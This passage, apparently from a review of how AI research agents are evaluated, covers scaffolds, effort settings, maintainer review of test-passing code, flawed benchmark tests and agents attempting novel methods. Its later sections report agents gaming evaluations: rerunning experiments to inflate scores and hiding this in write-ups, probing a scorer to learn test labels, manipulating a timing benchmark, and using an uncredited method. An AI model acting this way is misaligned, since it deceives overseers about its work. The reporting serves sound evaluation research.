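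METR's experiment is the main evidence against a large effect. It estimated time horizons for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and for GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. The difference between scaffolds was not statistically significant for either model. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

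One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. METR's default scaffolds probably also supply most of what its tasks require, so a commercial product can add little. Scaffolds can also affect some parts of the work more than others. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, the choice of commercial scaffold affected the share of spreadsheets that passed more than it affected the accuracy of the numbers.

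### More reasoning and more time

Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. They describe this in the abstract as more effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and for Anthropic's models "high" meant a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens.

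Newer models have benefited more from higher effort. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as coworkers in an organization, found that raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 percentage points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. The older finding is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it shows that a tester can't assume the highest setting is best.

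More reasoning can lower an agent's score by filling its context window. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5% at low reasoning effort, 19.7% at medium and 17.2% at high. High effort used almost twice as many tokens as medium, so the scaffold had to summarize the history more often, which Rank and colleagues believe lowered the score. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, rose from 13.8% at medium effort to 17.8% at high.

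An average can also hide tasks that an agent solves only at the lower effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found many such tasks, though some would appear by chance between two runs at the same setting. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which is closer to open-ended research, found that higher effort clearly increased resource use, but results improved only on some measures.

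The time limit also affects scores. After one hour, the agents on PostTrainBench averaged 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten, so a shorter test would have understated what it could do.

### Many attempts and one winner

A larger budget can also pay for more attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

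1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the agent achieves an 83% success rate only if something can identify a successful attempt. Picking one of the five at random still gives a 30% success rate.

Most real graders are somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of attempts are good, and a grader accepts all of those and one in five bad ones. If the tester submits a random accepted attempt, five tries give a success rate of 64%. More tries can't raise the rate above 68%, because only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) of accepted attempts are good. With a perfect grader, twenty tries would give 99.9%.

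In research, a reliable grader is usually available only when the goal is numerical. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tests agents on speedruns like those of Zhao and colleagues. It starts at least three runs for most models and continues the best one after 24 hours if it looks promising. This works because a program can measure training time, though Prime Intellect still finds it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. There is no similar measurement for ranking five explanations of why repeated documents do harm, so someone has to read them all and may choose the most persuasive one instead of the correct one.

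The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue. An agent with a 30% success rate might have a 30% chance on every task, or it might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the rest. In the second case, its success rate is still 30% after five tries at each task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models are right on every try, rather than on the best of several. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% under a stricter score that required sixteen correct answers, four for each variant in a family.

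If the sixteen answers were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Retries add little for the same reason. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of the questions. A research project resembles the stricter score when later steps rely on earlier ones and nobody catches the errors in between.

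### Does a tuned scaffold measure the model?

OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, since it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning. A test that discards this reasoning measures a configuration that few customers would choose. The argument is especially strong when the goal is to learn what a determined user could do with a model, because that user will look for a good scaffold.

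But a scaffold can also contain its designer's knowledge of the task. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of its public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with one of these scaffolds. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The first result shows that the model could perceive and play the game but needed a strategy that people had worked out. The foundation also published an extreme example, a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Designers can also leak answers by accident. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a customer-service scaffold because its worked examples included actual test tasks.

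In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet sensibly rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. OpenAI's two settings meet his conditions for acceptable settings.

A score from a specialized scaffold is still good evidence about a specialized use. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, scaffolds made for one benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a set of software problems. A laboratory that wants to reproduce hundreds of papers could reasonably build such a scaffold and use its higher score to estimate how well it would work.

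For open-ended research, it matters more whether a researcher or the model made the decisions. The prompt that DrugSAGE gives for AIRA-dojo requires the model to propose exactly one approach, use five fixed splits of the data and skip exploratory analysis. Those are a researcher's choices, and they would partly account for any good results. When a scaffold instead lets the agent build the helpful parts itself, the strategy comes from the model. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. GPT-6 Astra, given a place to run code, likewise wrote its own maze solver for one ARC-AGI-3 game and later added rules for combat and moving patrols.

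### What to hold fixed

To compare two models, a tester should give them the same instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts, and use the same method of choosing which attempt to submit. If a person tells one agent to keep going, the other should get the same message. When a shadow evaluation (where a paper's authors grade an agent's answer to their unpublished research question) was repeated, both the model and the scaffold changed, so the results cannot show which of them caused any difference.

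The scaffold is harder to equalize, because the same software may suit one model better than another. ARC Prize reports results from a shared scaffold separately from results with the developer's own features. This is probably the best solution available, although it doubles the work. Its policy also requires it to declare any tools it enables. But it bases each score on a single run, so the effect of luck is unknown.

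Testers should report cost alongside every score. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 in another, but the accuracies differed by two percentage points. Dollar figures go out of date quickly (the price of o3 has fallen by 80% since its release), so testers should also report tokens and say what the dollar figures include. Kapoor and colleagues' figures don't account for savings from caching, the reuse of text a model has already processed. Those savings can be large when an agent rereads a long history at every step.

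The ranking of agents can also depend on how the budget is measured. An agent that runs many quick experiments may win when the limit is on hours and lose when it is on the number of experiments. Prime Intellect therefore compared the models it tested at equal time, number of experiments and output. Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 led on all three, which is stronger evidence than a lead on only one.

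## Would experts accept work that passes automatic tests?

Experts often reject work that passes automatic tests. In the largest direct comparison, software experts rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests, even after adjusting for how strictly they judge human code. Tests also fail some code that follows the instructions. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from software, where a program and an expert can judge the same work.

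### Eighteen issues

METR first made the comparison on a small scale in August 2025, in a *Research Update* covering 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. METR had already used these issues in its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, so it knew how long each had taken a developer on the project. The average was 1.3 hours. Each issue also had tests, written by the person who wrote the human solution.

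Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in the plain ReAct scaffold without seeing the tests. It had internet access and found the human solution online in several runs, which METR excluded. In the remaining runs, its code passed every test 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

METR then picked one run per issue at random, and its staff reviewed 15 of them by hand. They found that the project could not merge any of the 15, meaning add the code to its official version, without substantial further work. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish the job, or 26 minutes where the code had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time a human developer took to do the whole task.

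Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, so finding that none of those four was ready to merge is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if half of all test-passing code were ready to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of four submissions was ready. The study is better evidence of which faults the tests miss than of how often they miss them.

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
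|---|---|---|
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or style-check errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests was more likely to work, but its other faults were about as common as in code that failed. The prompt may explain the missing documentation, since it never mentioned any, although a human contributor to such a well-documented project would probably have written some anyway. The prompt is less likely to explain the formatting errors, because it told the agent to test its work and run the project's style checks.

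### A function that passed every test

One of the issues is a request for a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. An emoji of a family of four looks like one character, but a computer stores it as four people linked by invisible joining codes. JavaScript's built-in function counts the stored units, so it can split the emoji. The new function takes a text, a start and an end, and must keep such characters whole.

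The human author wrote 26 tests. One checks that positions 0 to 3 of "hello" return "hel". Another uses a text of three emoji (a tulip, the family and a pointing hand) and checks that positions 1 to 2 return the whole family. Others cover an empty text, negative positions (which count from the end) and an end position beyond the last character. Claude's function passed them all. METR considers this strong evidence that the function works, and found no difference in behavior between it and the human version.

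The code inside is different, though. The human version calls a function that the library already has for counting visible characters. Claude wrote a new counting routine and added input checks that METR considers redundant. A future developer would have more code to read and two ways of counting to keep consistent. The tests can't detect any of this because they only run the function and compare its output with the expected answer. They also don't check the agent's own tests, documentation or formatting, all of which METR faulted. METR estimated the repair time at 15 minutes.

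On another issue, the tests missed a difference between Claude's code and the human's. The task was to write a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. Claude's version returned the array afterward and skipped empty slots, while the human version did neither. The instructions didn't specify which behavior was right, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure. If the human author had tested the return value, Claude's version would have failed.

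### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, this time with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI submissions for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The submissions came from five models, the oldest being the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

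The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They could accept a submission or request changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. METR counted code that failed the benchmark's automatic tests as rejected.

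Reviewers can also be fussy or inconsistent. To measure this, METR included 47 of the human solutions that the projects had in fact merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected rate = (share of AI submissions accepted) / 0.68

A model with 34% of its submissions accepted has a corrected rate of 50%, meaning maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted merged human work. The test scores need no correction because all the human solutions pass the tests.

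The average acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the average test score before the correction and 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI submissions passed the tests and about 23% satisfied a maintainer, or 33% with the correction.

The correction rests on only 47 human patches, so the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognized some human solutions, since the code was already in their projects. That would have made the human rate too high and the AI models' corrected rates too low. The human solutions had usually gone through rounds of feedback before the projects merged them, so 68% isn't the rate at which people succeed on a first try.

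But strictness about finishing touches doesn't mainly explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis, counting a submission as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests.

The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so differences in the projects' standards cannot be separated from differences in how strict the reviewers were.

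Some of the rejected submissions were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 got little more code accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, though more of its failures were only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

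The choice of grader matters even more when METR converts the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are imprecise because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

### Is the gap growing?

According to METR's trend lines, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If that is right, anyone who extrapolates from test scores will overestimate both current performance and how fast it is improving.

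The evidence for it is weak, as METR says. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and each trend line is based on only five models. Without GPT-5, the one model that did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, by contrast, acceptance rises faster than test scores. A different choice of models or projects could easily have reversed the overall result.

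METR doesn't conclude from the gap that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the failures. The setting was also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on. Newer models have since replaced all five.

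The 24 points therefore apply to first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025, and the figure may be much smaller for current agents that can respond to reviewers. Even so, passing the tests doesn't show that work is finished, because the maintainers sent back first drafts that had passed them.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the human solution to each issue. A submission must pass the tests that failed before the fix and not break those that already passed. The developer who wrote the fix usually wrote the new tests to check that particular fix, for colleagues who could read it. These tests may therefore depend on details that the issue description leaves out, as in SWE-bench Pro.

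When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it found that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many flawed tests remained. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 tries, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

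The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires one particular way of writing the solution. In one issue, a user wants a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs to show the types annotated in the code. The human solution happens to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it. If the agent puts the same logic under any other name, the import fails and none of the tests run.

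In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, a developer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once and wrote tests for all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

An unstated requirement can be fair. In one task from METR's first study, Claude had to add support for type aliases (alternative names for types) to Hypothesis, which generates test data for Python programs. Claude's solution failed two tests because it ignored any custom data generator that the user had registered for an alias. The issue describing the task didn't mention custom generators, but a comment on it advised handling aliases much like a similar existing feature and linked to the code, so a careful programmer could probably have worked out what to do.

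The 59.4% applies to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%, and the leading score at the time was 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

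### Why METR found so few wrongful rejections

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit makes that assumption look hard to defend, but when METR checked it, maintainers reviewed 31 failing submissions, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected acceptable code.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each organization counted. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted submissions that the tests rejected but a maintainer would accept. If a submission without `get_annotation` also contains a bug or is too clumsy to merge, METR doesn't count its rejection as wrongful. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI code that passed the tests, so they would probably also have turned down much of the working code that flawed tests rejected.

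OpenAI also examined cases where it expected problems. This explains less of the difference between its findings and METR's than it might seem to, because METR's 31 submissions had also failed their tests. But weaker models fail more often through their own mistakes, and some of METR's five models were weaker than o3.

METR's sample was also very small, and it wasn't random. It came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, while OpenAI's published examples of flawed tests all come from the other nine. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. At that rate, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12, though METR's main finding would still hold.

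OpenAI's next audit found both errors in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken despite its added requirements and exact names, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict. Others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass, which human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

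The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% were all impossible, no model could have exceeded 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks, either because the tests are lax or because the models guess or remember what the tests check for. Wrongful failures and undeserved passes partly cancel in the total, so a score may be roughly right even though many of the individual results are wrong.

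### Grading for mergeability

One remedy is to grade submissions on what maintainers care about. Human review of every submission would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers made tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed blockers, which are faults that would make them refuse to merge a change, and lesser points of quality, each with a weight. A submission that has any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

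Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't be testing for the fault.

One task is to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings that run to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same because both methods currently write to the same place, but if somebody later redirects the warnings, only the first line of these will be redirected. A test that compares output could not have caught this problem, but the maintainer required a fix before accepting the work.

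Criteria like this can also be too strict, since another maintainer might have let the warnings through. Lu and colleagues try to limit this by having each author write a valid solution unlike the official one and check that it passes. They say FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they apply the figure only to wrongly accepted solutions and in another they include wrongly rejected ones. The tasks are private, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily check either version of the claim.

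Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than its predecessor. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The table compares the models' scores on the two versions.

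| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

All eight models scored lower on the new version, but the top two lost about 10 points each, while the others lost between 19 and 27. Models with similar scores on the easier test can therefore differ a lot when they have to infer more of the requirements. The new tasks are also larger and come from more projects, so having to infer requirements may not explain the whole difference.

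Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on FrontierCode in November with 49.1%. A maintainer would not necessarily reject the other half of its work, because a submission with no blockers still loses points for lesser faults. The share with no blockers must therefore be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than the one people meet in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's official solution differs from the code that the project merged, in many cases because reviewers had found subtle mistakes in the merged version. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of merged human code, and FrontierCode's graders might accept even less.

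## Can agents find new methods when success is a checkable result?

Agents have found new methods when a program or a proof checker could confirm that the methods worked. In mathematics they have settled questions that had been open for decades. In machine learning they have beaten human results on several fixed metrics, mostly by combining and tuning known techniques. But when Epoch AI asked two agents for a training method as good as a recent human one, neither came close, and both inflated their results.

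### Proofs of long-open problems

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a late-1970s algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find even a large determinant quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

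On December 2, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a standard infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's model answered no with a five-page counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

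### Beating people on a fixed metric

Machine learning has no proof checkers, but some of its problems have a number that tracks success fairly well. One is weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker, less accurate one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. They scored each method by

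performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, and c is its accuracy after learning from correct ones. If the weak model gets 60% right and correct labels would take the strong one to 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat replies and recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and the researchers were only adapting existing methods. Still, several of the agents' successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. People had supplied those directions by giving each agent one vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged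 on a few familiar approaches and scored lower.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to find the correct answers. An agent would pick a test item it was unsure about and submit two sets of predictions that differed only on that item. Whichever set scored higher contained the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted this or the agents' other tricks.

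They therefore tried two of the discovered ideas on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not optimized for. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The 0.97 is therefore a real result on one dataset with two small models, but weak evidence of a generally useful method.

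In a follow-up with better controls, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours, which is a short time to devise a training method. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' results, so they were probably not limited by a shortage of ideas.

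The NanoGPT speedrun is a tougher comparison because people have competed at it in public for years. Without hints, the older agents that Zhao and colleagues tested recovered at most a fifth of each human improvement. Prime Intellect uses a version that counts training steps instead of minutes and lets agents change only the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments), its settings and the model's starting values.

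In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. But it built heavily on methods that human competitors were posting. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

The agents in the larger test in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Across 153 runs with 18 models, the best result was 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that this result took 811 experiments over almost nine days. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

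None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the better models tested them more effectively. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Fable 5 retested ideas that had failed earlier, in case they worked with a newer recipe, and began testing pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

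Results from the official competition are similar. METR (2026) found four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four came from specially built systems, and METR described the agents' contributions as "relatively shallow".

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires agents to invent a new method as well as achieve a better score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of refining a language model after its main training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human method that neither model had seen, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

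SDPO uses a model as its own teacher. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains, the model first writes an answer y to a question x and receives feedback f, such as a correct solution. The same model then goes through its answer again with the feedback in view, and at each point predicts what should come next. Training reduces the difference between its predictions with and without the feedback:

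loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from a second set, the teacher's, which stays fixed during training. Suppose the model makes a mistake in the last addition when calculating 17 × 24. When it is given the correct answer, 408, its predictions change mainly at that addition, so training corrects that step and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. A simple right-or-wrong reward would penalize the whole answer.

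Sol was the only one of the two to improve the main metrics, and on a generous reading its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. For example, a new method might be 3.5 points above the baseline after 1,000 steps, when SDPO is 10 points above it. If each of the new method's steps takes twice as long, it will have done only 500 steps by the time SDPO finishes, and may be just 1.5 points above the baseline. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the scope of the task, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods it had access to.

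Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed it did. Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their methods at length as if the methods were new and effective.

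Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by starting from a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the code for "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the published result. Knowing the method therefore didn't ensure success, just as agents given hints in earlier benchmarks often failed to make the hinted method work.

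SDPO is a demanding baseline, though. It was published because it worked, and nobody counts the human projects that used as much computing power and produced nothing. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of processor time might not have matched it either. InnovationEval shows, on only one task, that these agents could not reliably produce a publishable training method, but it cannot show how far they are below an ordinary researcher because no people attempted the same task.

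### How reruns manufacture progress

Training involves chance, for example in the order in which a model sees its examples, so two runs of the same recipe get slightly different scores. Suppose a new method does nothing, and its scores follow a bell curve around the baseline's average of 50 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of n runs will on average score

50 + 1 × cₙ

where cₙ is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An agent that runs the useless method ten times and reports the best result will therefore claim about 51.5, or one and a half standard deviations above the truth. It will also beat a single run of the baseline ten times out of eleven, since any of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Every number in its report can be accurate.

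Testing the winning run on held-out questions, which weren't used to choose it, removes some of this false gain. The run may have scored well because it happened to suit the original questions, and that advantage disappears on new ones. But chance may also have produced a slightly better model, which will do better on any test. If each kind of luck accounts for half the variance, the best of ten still averages about 50.8 on the held-out questions. Only retraining from scratch with the same method brings the average back to 50. Anyone judging the method therefore needs fresh runs, though a company that just wants a good model can keep the lucky one.

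To claim a record under Prime Intellect's rules, an agent had to submit its recipe to a program that used it to train a model eight times, with random seeds the agent couldn't change. The average error had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the real target of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that this margin leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. At that rate, an agent that made 100 independent claims would have nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once by luck, so important records are worth checking with another set of runs on new seeds.

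### ResearchGym and the CIFAR speedrun

Other tests have withheld a human method and asked agents to match its results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code of five well-regarded conference papers and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had beaten. An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best older method in one of its 15 attempts.

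The one success was a method for explaining a model's predictions about data that change over time. It scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper's method and 0.448 for the older one. The older method's score varies by only about 0.013 between runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the gain. On a second measure, the agent's method scored 0.525, below the older method's 0.573, but it beat the paper's method on the average of the two measures.

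The agents also gave different names to similar methods. In more than 20 runs on one task, which was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones, every method combined the same two known techniques. When Garikaparthi and colleagues described the withheld idea to the agent, it still did not beat the older methods. In one of those runs, the agent understood the idea well, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any.

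These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately by having the model design experiments and interpret the results while another agent wrote all the code. On eight fixed research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two results are compatible because the agents in InnovationEval also had to write the code and weren't given a fixed problem as narrow as these.

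In the CIFAR speedrun, agents found a real improvement but also gamed the clock. The goal is to train a program as fast as possible, on one graphics processor, to sort small photographs into ten categories with 94% accuracy. In five runs each, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. People had long used this technique on larger photographs but apparently not in this competition. The idea also came up in the other two models' runs, but neither model tried it.

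The timing program measured a much larger improvement for Fable 5, about 22%. Fable 5 had moved some of the work to before the clock started, and had left the processor idle for 60 seconds before each timed run so that it would be cool and run faster. It also resubmitted almost identical programs to try to get a faster machine, which is another way of picking the best of many noisy runs. After the testers removed these tricks and ran the solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

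Fable 5 often used such tricks just after finishing what it treated as its real work, when the scaffold prompted it to keep improving. Automatic prompts to continue can therefore push an agent toward gaming once it runs out of ideas.

### Why has mathematics gone better?

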